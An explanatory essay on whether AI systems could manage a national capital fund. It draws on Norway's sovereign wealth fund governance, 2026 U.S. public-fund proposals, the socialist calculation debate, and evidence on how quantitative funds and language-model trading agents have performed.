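# Delegating the management of a national capital fund to AI systems

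## How a public fund is run today and what AI already does in it

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns and professional investors run. Governments usually build one from surplus revenue, as Norway and Alaska did with oil, and pass laws on how money enters the fund and when it may leave. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the largest. It held about $2.3 trillion in August 2026 and covered roughly a quarter of Norwegian public spending, up from a tenth a decade earlier, according to a Reuters report in HotNews.ro's *Șeful celui mai mare fond suveran din lume*. The fund's value comes to about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

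A national capital fund is a public fund that holds shares and other productive assets on behalf of all citizens. Norway's fund fits this definition, but it holds small stakes in many companies and invests only outside Norway. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) reported that the fund holds on average 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. Because of AI, people have begun to discuss a different kind of fund, one that would own most of its own country's economy.

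The argument for public ownership depends on how income divides between wages and capital. If software and robots take over a growing share of paid work, more income goes to whoever owns them. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the top tenth of Americans already hold 93 percent of equities. Public ownership would send part of the return to everyone else. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly twenty years, doubts that Washington has the consensus and discipline to run one well.

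Two American proposals from 2026 would create public funds that hold stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes, among ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory", a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The passage on the fund, which Gardels quotes, leaves the source of the first capital to later talks between policymakers and AI companies and names no manager. The Next Web, in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), reported only that the fund would be managed nationally. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is far more detailed. Any company with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give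 the Treasury 50 percent of its equity. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the fund's resulting value at $7 trillion. The President would appoint a commission of seven from congressional lists, subject to Senate confirmation, to manage the fund and vote its shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these five goals or set any measure of results, and it has no rule on whether the commissioners may hire outside fund managers or hand decisions to software. It caps staff pay at a federal salary grade, which would probably make experienced investors hard to recruit.

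According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Neither proposal is for a fund that owns most of the economy. But a fund that owned half of the AI industry would get closer to that if AI companies came to produce most of a country's output, which is roughly the future both proposals are meant for.

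### From citizens to portfolio managers

Norway has had thirty years to work out who makes which decisions about its fund. *Strategy 28*, Norges Bank Investment Management's plan for the fund's next three years, says that the fund belongs to the Norwegian people and that Government and Parliament represent them. Citizens therefore elect the people who make decisions about the portfolio instead of making those decisions directly.

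The Storting, Norway's parliament, passed the Government Pension Fund Act, which makes the Ministry of Finance formally responsible for the fund. According to the ministry's *Governance framework*, the Storting must endorse both the main decisions on risk and return and the framework for responsible investment.

The ministry writes the mandate, which sets the fund's objective, reference portfolio and limits. The objective is the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk. The reference portfolio is 70 percent equities and 30 percent bonds, and the manager may deviate from it only within risk limits. Norges Bank, the central bank, makes the investment decisions and votes the fund's shares independently of the ministry.

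Within Norges Bank, the Executive Board is responsible for the fund. The Government appoints all nine members: the governor, two deputy governors and six outside members. Under its rules of procedure, the board sets principles for managing the fund and supervises day-to-day management. No statute requires its members to know anything about investment, though the ministry reviews the board's collective expertise every year.

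The mandate from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2023) also requires the board to advise the ministry on strategy, but the ministry decides whether to follow that advice. In November 2023 the board recommended that the fund be free to buy unlisted equities, which are shares not traded on an exchange. In April 2024 the ministry told parliament that it did not wish to allow this on the information it had, and the fund still may not invest in unlisted equities as a general class. The ministry can also take powers back. Under temporary ethical guidelines, the bank has stopped deciding which companies to exclude on ethical grounds.

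The board delegates operations to Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the bank's investment arm, whose chief executive is Nicolai Tangen. According to NBIM's *Governance model*, he sets policies and gives mandates to his leader group, which gives out narrower investment mandates in its own areas. Portfolio managers, at the bottom of the chain, buy and sell. Those who specialise in particular companies have authority to act on what NBIM calls "conviction rather than consensus". Outside firms hold a further 114 mandates covering about 5 percent of the equity portfolio. Reports on performance and risk go back up the same chain, and *NBIM Governance Model* (2010) shows an auditor or control body at each level.

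The people at the bottom decide less than one might think. Technology companies grew from about 20 to about 32 percent of the fund's equity portfolio in five years, a large change in what Norwegians own. Trond Grande, NBIM's deputy chief executive, called this "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken" in Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). Technology shares rose, so their weight in the reference portfolio rose, and the fund followed. In September the governor and Tangen advised the ministry, which makes the decision, against caps on single companies or sectors.

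### The terms, and an invented fund

Every link in the chain has what economists call a principal-agent problem with the link below it. A principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different, such as higher pay or a quieter life. Checking on the agent takes time and expertise, and principals usually delegate because they are short of these. Most links are both agent and principal. NBIM, for example, is the board's agent and the principal of its own portfolio managers.

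A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act with care and loyalty in another's interest, as a trustee must for the beneficiaries of a trust or a director for a company. The Sanders bill would loosen this duty for the directors whom the public fund sends to company boards, allowing them to pursue the bill's five goals even against the company's financial interests.

An owner measures the manager's risk and return against a reference portfolio called the benchmark. Active return is the fund's return minus the benchmark's. Suppose that in some year equities return 10 percent and bonds 2 percent. Norway's benchmark, which is 70 percent equities and 30 percent bonds, then returns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 percent. If the fund earned 7.9 percent, its active return was 0.3 percentage points, or 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Only the active return is evidence of the manager's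 skill, and in a single year it may be luck. The other 7.6 percent came from the markets and the ministry's choice of benchmark.

In a review of the first two years of its 2023–2025 strategy, Norges Bank Investment Management reported an average active return of 25 basis points a year since the fund began. Over 2023 and 2024 the fund fell 32 basis points behind its benchmark, partly because of a cautious position on equities. Even a margin this small is worth having, because 25 basis points on $2.3 trillion is nearly $6 billion a year.

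The example here uses an invented fund because Norway's is a poor guide to arithmetic for a whole economy. The invented fund is worth 10 trillion, in no particular currency, and owns 80 percent of its country's business capital. If it holds nothing else, the country's business capital is worth 12.5 trillion, and private owners have the remaining 2.5 trillion. One basis point of the fund is 1 billion. An active return like Norway's would bring in 25 billion a year, and an error that cost 1 percent of the fund's value would cost 100 billion.

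### What AI does in the Norwegian fund now

In March 2026 Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, told a seminar that around half of the 700 employees write their own software tools with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic (Reuters, *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*). This makes the fund heavily reliant on a single supplier. Staff use the tools mainly to gather information before making decisions themselves.

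King describes two of the larger projects. The first, which NBIM nicknamed "bad apples", is an agentic system, meaning that it carries out a series of steps on its own. It searches news, government filings and local media in several languages for signs of trouble at the fund's 7,000 companies, and human analysts investigate what it flags. The second drafts agendas for the roughly 3,200 meetings a year between portfolio managers and company executives, each of which takes about three hours to prepare. The dedicated AI team behind such work had ten members in October 2026, according to Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026).

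Automation has gone further in trading. Norges Bank Investment Management has fully automated parts of its bond trading, and it uses AI to predict changes in market indices and to reduce the cost of trading equities. Tangen told Reuters that the fund does not automate investment decisions, except that AI analyses when to trade and when to hold off.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) handles 49 million transactions a year and has automated 98 percent of them. Its strategy does not define a transaction, but the count must include far more than purchases and sales, because NBIM settled only 930,734 transactions in 2023 and 2024 combined. The 49 million is about a hundred times the number of trades settled in a year. Most of it is presumably record-keeping and messages between systems, which ordinary software has handled for decades. The 98 percent figure is evidence that the back office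 is efficient, but not that machines choose the investments.

The benefits are also hard to measure. Tangen has spoken of savings "in the billions" of kroner without giving figures. In May he said that all 680 employees used AI daily and that their productivity had risen by more than 20 percent. A few weeks later, Grande said in Digi.no's *Tangen skrøt av stor KI-effekt* that the productivity figure was not very scientific and was more of an ambition. NBIM had got it by asking employees to estimate the effect themselves.

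### A ladder of delegation

NBIM's official statements about its plans for AI seem to differ. NBIM writes in its strategy that "Technology will augment our judgment, not replace it." Kirkeberg told Reuters he expected the fund to trust an agent with some of the decisions at some stage, while "we just monitor what it does". He added that this was not happening yet and that human oversight would remain essential.

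The two can both hold for a while, since the strategy runs for three years and Kirkeberg gave no date, but they describe different jobs. An analyst who reads an AI system's report and then decides whether to sell is judging a company, while someone who watches an agent sell is judging the agent, which is a different and possibly harder skill. The officials said NBIM is waiting because the tools still make errors, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. Tangen's other reason, that a long-term investor is under less pressure to automate than a high-frequency trader, should last longer.

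It helps to separate five levels of delegation.

| Level | What the AI system does | What people still do | Who holds this role in Norway today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gathers and analyses information, recommends | Take every decision | Analysts, with AI tools |
| Execution | Carries out a decision, choosing the timing and size of orders | Decide what to buy, sell or vote for | Traders and trading algorithms |
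| Bounded decisions | Decides alone within tight limits on amount or type of asset | Set the limits, monitor, reverse mistakes | Portfolio managers |
| Full discretion | Runs the whole portfolio and votes the shares under the mandate | Write the mandate, judge the results | NBIM, under the Executive Board |
| Setting the strategy | Chooses the objective, benchmark and limits | Approve, at most | The ministry, with the Storting's endorsement |

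A system counts as an AI manager if it makes investment or governance decisions for the fund, even if only bounded ones. NBIM's systems now give advice and, in parts of trading, handle execution. Kirkeberg was describing systems that make bounded decisions.

The boundaries are less clear than a table suggests. Suppose the "bad apples" system flags 50 companies out of 7,000. Analysts decide what to do about the 50, but the system has in effect decided that nobody will look at the other 6,950 that week. Advice that staff nearly always follow is also close to a decision, even if a person still has to approve it.

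Different steps in delegating more to AI would need approval from different bodies. A new objective or benchmark goes to the ministry and the Storting, Norway's parliament. The chief executive and his leader group decide investment mandates within NBIM, so under the published division of roles they could probably give an AI agent a small mandate of its own without a parliamentary vote, unless the board or the ministry insisted on one.

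## Which decisions remain when one fund owns most companies

A portfolio manager at Norway's fund earns an active return by holding more of some listed companies than the benchmark does, and less of others. When she chooses well, the gain comes at the expense of other investors, nearly all of them foreign, and Norway is richer. The invented fund can gain little this way, because it already owns 80 percent of its country's business capital and at home can trade only with the private owners of the rest. If it sells 10 billion of shares in a company whose price then falls by a fifth, the buyers lose 2 billion that the fund would otherwise have lost. If those buyers live in the country, the country has gained nothing, since it has the same factories and software as before.

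Private owners hold only 2.5 trillion. To earn an active return like Norway's, 25 billion a year, the fund would have to take 1 percent of that wealth from them every year, and they would presumably soon stop trading with it. Choosing shares well has a wider benefit, because informed buying and selling moves prices, and prices help show which industries can use more capital. But a fund this large would move prices with its own orders, which would also make its returns hard to measure.

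Four decisions remain: how much new capital each company and new venture gets, who sits on boards, which mergers and closures go ahead, and how much citizens receive. Norway's fund can leave nearly all of them to others. In practice, the companies' own boards and managers make most decisions, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Voting is one of our most important means of influence*. An owner of 80 percent can also leave decisions to a board, but it has to choose the members.

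### Dividing up new capital

Suppose the invented fund's share of company profits is 600 billion in a year, after the companies replace worn-out equipment, and citizens receive 300 billion of it. The manager must divide the other 300 billion between existing companies and new ventures. To do that well, it needs to know what each project would cost and earn, how likely it is to fail, and what the same money would earn elsewhere. In most economies, bidding among investors supplies the last figure, but there is little bidding where one fund provides most of the capital.

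Economists have argued about a harder version of this problem for a century, in the economic calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, opened it with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). If the state owns all the land, machines and factories, he argued, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Planners considering a new railway then cannot add up the cost of the steel, land and labour it would use and compare the total with the value of what those resources could produce elsewhere.

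The economy would keep most of the prices that Mises thought socialism would lose, because companies would still buy steel, hire workers and sell to customers, and private investors would still trade a fifth of the capital. But it would lose most of the rivalry between owners of capital. In *Human Action* (1949), Mises dismissed schemes in which public managers imitate a market because officials, unlike investors, do not risk their own wealth when they move capital between industries. The same objection applies to an AI manager, which has no wealth to lose.

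Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied to Mises in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that planners could find prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for each capital good. Factory managers would take the prices as given, produce at the lowest cost, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of a good that ran short and lower the price of one whose stocks piled up.

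The fund could ration capital in the same way. For example, the manager announces that new projects must return at least 5 percent. Companies ask for 500 billion, so the manager raises the requirement to 6 percent and then 7, until requests fall to 300 billion. This is close to a fixed rule and needs no model of the economy. But it may take ten years to find out that a factory was a bad investment, far longer than the few weeks it takes to notice a steel shortage. Until then, the money goes to the companies that forecast the highest returns, whether or not their forecasts are honest.

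Friedrich Hayek, also of the Austrian school, thought the planners' main problem was knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that economic decisions depend largely on local and passing facts, such as a machine standing half idle, and that the people who know these facts cannot send them all to a central office. Prices convey the part of this knowledge that others need. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in under a second. That answered critics who had said nobody could do the arithmetic, but not Hayek, because the computer would still need those local facts.

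AI reopens the question because language models can use material that does not fit in statistical tables, such as contracts, emails and recorded conversations. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that AI can turn know-how that only local staff had into information that others can use, and let a central decision-maker process far more of it. Both changes favour central control, though the paper is about control of firms and assets, not state planning. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski had argued in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that giant companies plan internally on the scale of national economies. The usual objection is that Walmart buys and sells at prices set in outside markets.

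Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that the knowledge planners need does not exist until people trade their own property, so no computer can collect it beforehand. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde puts more weight on behaviour in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that people change what they do when the rules change, which makes old data a poor guide, and that they have reasons to misreport what they know.

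These objections are weaker for existing operations than for new ones. An AI manager could read a factory's sensors and accounts directly, so it would depend less on what the factory's boss chose to report. A product nobody has sold yet has no such records, and investors have good reasons to disagree about it. A founder turned down by one investor can try another, and some successful companies needed many attempts to get funded. Copies of a single AI model would tend to give the founder the same answer each time. The fund could restore some variety of judgment by giving separate budgets to several independent managers, human or AI.

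Rules could allocate some of the capital. Companies could keep a set share of their profits, and the rest could go only to projects that meet a required return. Choosing new ventures would still take judgment, and it would also attract lobbying. *Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Dixon, Schena and Capapé, 2022) notes that a fund investing at home has to reconcile its commercial interests with the state's industrial policy and with pressure from local interests. An AI manager might resist a minister's pressure better than an official would, but the minister could still press whoever writes the AI's instructions.

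### Choosing directors

Norway's fund holds stakes too small to order a company to do anything, whereas the invented fund could replace the board of any company that refused an order. Norway's fund relies on persuasion, and its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), has tried to measure how well that works. NBIM used AI to analyse notes from 32,000 company meetings, then looked more closely at 59 companies it had urged to adopt a net-zero emissions target. It found that 17 percent of them, about ten companies, had set one, a higher rate than among similar companies it had not approached. That is a small number, and NBIM chose which companies to approach, so its persuasion may not explain the difference.

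Choosing directors would take a great deal of work. If the fund controlled 2,000 companies with eight directors each, and directors served for three years, it would have to fill about 5,300 seats a year, or more than 20 every working day. For each seat, the manager would need to know the candidate's record, what the company lacks, and whether the present directors ever challenge the chief executive. Much of the information on that last point comes from private conversations.

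Fixed rules can screen out some board candidates. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), the firm generally withholds its vote from directors of North American companies who miss more than a quarter of meetings without a valid excuse, and from chief executives who sit on more than two other public boards. A simple program could apply both rules using company filings. When rival groups of candidates compete for board seats, however, the firm decides case by case, considering the company's long-term performance, management's record and the nominees' qualifications.

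A small shareholder also votes on candidates who have already been nominated, whereas a controlling owner has to find the candidates itself. Norway's fund supports the board by default, and in 2025 it voted as boards recommended on 94 percent of resolutions. If an owner with 80 percent of the shares did so on every resolution, each board would in effect choose its own members.

### Mergers, closures and payouts

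In an ordinary takeover, the buyer has to offer a price that the target's shareholders will accept. If the fund owns 80 percent of both companies, it receives as a seller what it pays as a buyer, so the price is weak evidence of whether the merger is a good idea. The manager has to find out whether the merger would lower costs or only let the combined company charge more. Suppose a merger adds 5 billion to profits purely through higher prices. The fund gains 4 billion, while the country's citizens pay most of the 5 billion as customers. A manager told only to maximise the fund's return would approve it. A rule could forbid mergers above a certain market share, but it would also block some useful ones.

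Closures raise a problem that the economist János Kornai, drawing on his study of socialist economies, called the soft budget constraint in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). When a company expects its owner to cover its losses, it has less reason to cut costs or drop a failing product. To decide whether to close a company, the fund's manager needs to know whether the losses are temporary and what the company's workers and equipment could produce elsewhere. The company's own managers know most about this, but they also have the strongest reason to be optimistic. A fixed rule has an advantage here. If the fund never gives new money to a company that cannot pay its debts, the company goes into bankruptcy, and company managers know in advance that nobody will rescue them. The rule will sometimes close a company that a patient owner would have saved, and it will be hard to keep to when a town's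 main employer is about to fail.

The payout to citizens is the decision best suited to a fixed rule. Norway already has such a rule, under which the government aims over time to spend no more than the fund's expected real return, currently put at 3 percent a year. Norway's payout has little effect on investment in Norwegian companies because the fund invests abroad, but in the invented fund, every unit paid to citizens is one that companies cannot invest. A 3 percent payout from the invented fund is 300 billion, which leaves another 300 billion for new capital. Raising the payout to 4 percent would cut the amount left for new capital by a third, to 200 billion.

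Market prices cannot determine that figure, because it depends on how people weigh their own consumption against that of later generations. Lange accepted that his planning board would set the rate of saving arbitrarily. An AI manager could forecast the effects of each rate, but the choice seems plainly one for a legislature. The rule would still need a definition, because a percentage of the fund's value depends on someone's estimate of that value, which is uncertain when most of the shares never change hands.

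### What software has been allowed to decide

The closest existing example of an AI manager for shareholder votes is at JPMorgan. Large investors have long paid proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote at thousands of shareholder meetings. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm told staff it would stop using them in the United States, which the bank called an industry first (Reuters, *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, 2026). The replacement is an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ, which manages voting, analyses data on more than 3,000 company meetings a year, and gives recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, 2026).

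Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that J.P. Morgan Asset Management would rely solely on Proxy IQ and might be making itself the new gatekeeper of shareholder votes. The firm manages more than $7 trillion, so the worry about concentration is fair, but "solely" overstates what the software decides. Under the voting guidelines the firm issued in April, a committee of senior staff approves the rules every year. Staff may override a rule in a particular case but must record doing so. An official in each region decides which contested votes go to portfolio managers. On the ladder of delegation, Proxy IQ gives advice and handles some execution. Still, a portfolio manager who receives recommendations for thousands of meetings will probably accept most of them without reading them.

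International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, has given its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer's seat, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office describes as non-voting. The system's first board meeting was on 6 May 2024, and IHC (2024) credited it with analysing decades of business data for the directors. IHC (2025) later made the stronger claim that it was "executing strategic tasks". These are the company's own claims about a project it is promoting. As an observer, the system can influence a decision only if a voting director agrees with its output.

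On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a virtual assistant, minister for public procurement, with the job of independently assessing every bid for a government contract (Akin Gump, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, 2025). Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had started that January as a chatbot, and its new title overstated how much its powers had grown. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. Almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described evaluating tenders as something Diella would eventually help with.

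*AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that an anti-corruption operation in December 2025 led to security measures against eight people, including the director general of the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, and her deputy. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews. If they are right, the agency that built the supposedly incorruptible minister was selling contracts. An AI system's inability to take bribes offers little protection if the people who maintain it can be bribed. Separately, Anila Bisha, the actress who lent Diella her face and voice, has asked a court to stop the government using them and is seeking €1 million in damages, according to DW.

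Rama later announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and gave a more modest account of how the two would work. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand. This safeguard is useful for a tender because the file is finite and the losers have a strong reason to read it. The same right would help a company that the fund had refused capital, but it would help less if the decision rested on comparing that company with thousands of others.

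### A fund with no manager

A country could try to avoid handing these decisions to anyone. The fund would hold 80 percent of every listed company indefinitely, collect the dividends, pay out a fixed share and do nothing else. It would cost almost nothing to run, and an auditor could check its holdings against a list. Norway's fund already works partly like this, since it stays close to its benchmark. But it can be passive because its stakes are small, and other owners set the prices and vote out bad directors.

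When the fund owns 80 percent of a company, doing nothing is also a decision, most obviously in shareholder votes. If the fund abstains, the private owners decide everything with their 20 percent, and anyone who holds just over 10 percent of the company controls it. That person could then steer the company's contracts to another business they own outright. Voting in the same proportions as the private owners has the same result. If the fund always votes with the board, nobody can remove the board.

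The fund could instead pass its votes to citizens, as Torrenzano wants fund managers to do for their investors. He notes that only 8 percent of BlackRock's funds offer this and that many individual shareholders never vote. Citizens with a tiny interest in each of thousands of companies would have even less reason to vote. J.P. Morgan Asset Management lets an outside service vote shares that only certain index-tracking funds hold, but this just moves the decision to another manager.

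The fund must also decide whether to buy new shares when companies issue them. Suppose it owns 80 percent of a company that asks its shareholders for 10 billion. If the fund always buys its full portion, it pays 8 billion whatever the money is for, and any board can draw on public capital at will. If it never buys, growing companies have to raise the money from private investors, and the fund's stake in them shrinks. Takeover bids also require a decision, and an 80 percent owner's decision settles the outcome.

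Start-ups are the hardest part of the economy to cover with a passive rule, because a list of public companies does not include them. Private investors could finance them and sell 80 percent to the fund when the start-ups go public. But the sellers would know that a fund with trillions had to buy most of every company they listed, and they would raise their prices. To avoid overpaying, the fund would need someone to judge what each new company is worth.

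## What automated investment managers have achieved so far

Computers have chosen investments with little daily human input for decades. These automated managers fall into roughly four groups: rule-based quantitative funds, machine-learning funds, robo-advisers, and agents built on large language models.

### How each kind of system decides

In a rule-based quantitative fund, staff write a trading rule, test it on past prices and leave a computer to apply it. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) examines a simple rule. Every day the program compares each stock's return on the previous day with the average of all stocks. It buys the stocks that did worse than average and sells short the ones that did better, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The size of each position is proportional to the difference between the stock's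 return and the average. If the average stock rose 1 percent, the program spends three times as much on a stock that fell 2 percent as on one that did not move. Purchases and short sales are equal in value, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have little effect on the fund's profit. The fund profits when some of the previous day's price moves reverse.

In a machine-learning fund, people choose the data and the goal, and the program works out the trading rule. In reinforcement learning, one such method, the program tries out trades and adjusts itself towards whatever earned the highest reward. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward equal to the return divided by volatility, the size of the price swings. A program trained on this reward learns to hold less when prices swing widely. Staff can watch what the finished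 rule does but may not be able to put the rule into words.

Robo-advisers are online services for households. A customer fills in a questionnaire about goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, a standard formula turns the answers into a mix of investments, and software restores that mix when prices move (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025, *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*). Most of the judgment is in the formula, which people wrote in advance.

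An agent built on a language model puts prices, news and the state of its account into a prompt, asks the model what to buy or sell, and sends the answer to a broker. Some developers add a memory that stores daily news separately from annual reports. Others use one copy of the model to analyze facts, another to estimate investors' mood, and a third to choose the trade. Because these agents can read almost anything, they are the most likely candidates for the broader decisions of a national fund.

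### Returns after costs

The best comparison of human and computer managers covers hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and wealthy people. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) studied over 9,000 of them from 1996 to 2014, using returns after fees and trading costs. It classed a fund as systematic, meaning a computer chose its trades, if the fund's description contained words such as "algorithm" or "statistical", and otherwise as discretionary. It then subtracted from each group's returns what the group would have earned from well-known sources of return, such as holding shares or buying recent winners. Investors call the remainder alpha and treat it as a measure of skill.

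Among macro funds, which bet on whole markets such as currencies and government bonds, systematic funds had an alpha of 4.9 percent a year and discretionary funds 1.6 percent. But the systematic funds were also about twice as volatile, at 10.9 percent against 5.1, so their lead is much smaller when alpha is divided by volatility, at 0.45 against 0.31. Among equity funds, the systematic group had a slightly lower alpha, 1.1 percent against 1.2, but a higher ratio of alpha to volatility, 0.34 against 0.25.

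Part of the macro lead depends on a judgment call. Macro funds tend to gain in turbulent markets, and Harvey and colleagues credited them for the cost of providing that protection, which added 3.2 points to the systematic figure and 1.3 to the discretionary one. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds. Even so, it is hard to conclude from their results that computers did worse than people. The data company Preqin later found, in *Discretionary CTAs Are Outperforming Their Systematic Counterparts*, that among funds that trade futures, human managers were ahead during the pandemic, when systematic funds struggled to adjust.

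Harvey's systematic group mixes hand-written rules with machine learning, and there is little public evidence on machine learning alone. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) reports that Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it was using AlphaGPT, a system that comes up with trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. The article gives no returns. Bridgewater, another large hedge-fund firm, opened a fund in 2024 that relies mainly on machine learning, but two years is far too short to judge it. If such a fund were truly as good as the average systematic macro fund, with an alpha of 4.9 percent and volatility of 10.9 percent, luck would typically move its average annual return over two years by 10.9/√2, or nearly 8 percentage points. The alpha would take about 20 years to reach twice the typical effect of luck, a common threshold for statistical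 significance.

The clearest gain from robo-advisers is lower cost. Feng and colleagues cite a study of Canadian households in which portfolios run by human advisers cost about 2.5 percent a year, about 1.5 points more than comparable funds that adjust with the investor's age. Over 30 years, 100,000 grows to 432,000 at 5 percent a year, but only to 281,000 at 3.5 percent. Cheap automation can save a household a lot of money even if the software has no skill at choosing investments. A national fund has much less to gain, because large funds already manage money cheaply.

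### Trials of language-model agents

Language-model agents have been trading in public only since about 2025, mostly with poor results. In the Alpha Arena contest, the laboratory Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported the results. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models simulated accounts to trade at live prices in US stocks and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession. The largest trial comes from a company that lets customers set up their own trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by company employees Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), reported on two groups of these agents.

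| Source | Agents and market | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForkLog | 6 models, $10,000 each, cryptocurrencies | About 2 weeks | 2 gained and 4 lost, from +22% to −59% |
| Yu and colleagues | 21 models, simulated money, US stocks | 50 trading days | All gained, from 1.8% to 6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | The same 21 models, Polymarket | 50 trading days | 17 of 21 lost |
| Barton and colleagues | 3,505 accounts, real money, novelty cryptocurrencies | 21 days | 16% made a profit |
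| Barton and colleagues | 117 accounts, mostly simulated money, contracts that track asset prices | 1 week of a longer trial | 15% were ahead, against 53% of ordinary traders on the same exchange |

The results table for LiveTradeBench has no comparison with a market index, so a rising market could account for all of the agents' gains in US stocks. Yu and colleagues also recalculated the returns as if each agent had acted some days late. If the agents had timed their trades well, a delay should have reduced their returns, but in US stocks a two-day delay increased them very slightly.

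High fees explain some of the losses in Barton's first group, whose accounts paid 2.3 percent on every trade, but the second group lost $148,000 even before fees. For options, which are contracts whose value can change much faster than the price of the underlying shares, *LiveOption (2026)* found that the typical return was negative in every task.

Model rankings also change from contest to contest. Alibaba's Qwen won both Alpha Arena and a currency-trading trial described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena but last in the currency trial, where it lost 15.1 percent. A new version of Grok won the next Alpha Arena season after its predecessor had come fifth, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that the same model can trade very differently from run to run,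 and nobody can rerun a live contest to find out how much of the result was luck.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) avoided that problem by replaying three stretches of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the fall of 2022, and a rising market in 2026. Six models traded in 91 runs that included trading costs, and they received each headline only after it was public. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 market, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could not have ranked them reliably.

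None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a margin of error that just reached zero. In the typical run, exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78 percent of the return. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from luck.

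The agents did worst during the market crash and rebound of 2020, when a national fund would most need steady judgment. They sold near the bottom and missed much of the recovery. They had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14 percent at its low in March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

The strongest models might do better than Wang's six, which ranged from a very small one to mid-size commercial ones, but there is little evidence of this so far. Barton and colleagues gave 416 recorded trading situations to several frontier models and could not distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions. In LiveTradeBench, a model's score for general ability had almost no correlation with its stock returns, and models with higher scores tended to do worse on Polymarket.

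### How a record can mislead

Managers usually advertise better results than these, partly because of survivorship bias. Suppose 100 funds have no skill, and in their first year half of them beat the market by 10 points while the rest fall short by 10. If the losers close, a database that lists only living funds shows an average lead of 10 points, although investors as a group gained nothing over the market. Harvey and colleagues guarded against this by including funds that had closed. They also dropped the returns from before a fund joined the database, since funds with a bad early record have little reason to supply it.

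The same error can affect the choice of stocks. Wang's agents chose from 56 companies that are large today. Holding all 56 equally would have earned 40.1 percent in 2020, against 17.2 percent for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but nobody in 2020 knew which companies would be large today.

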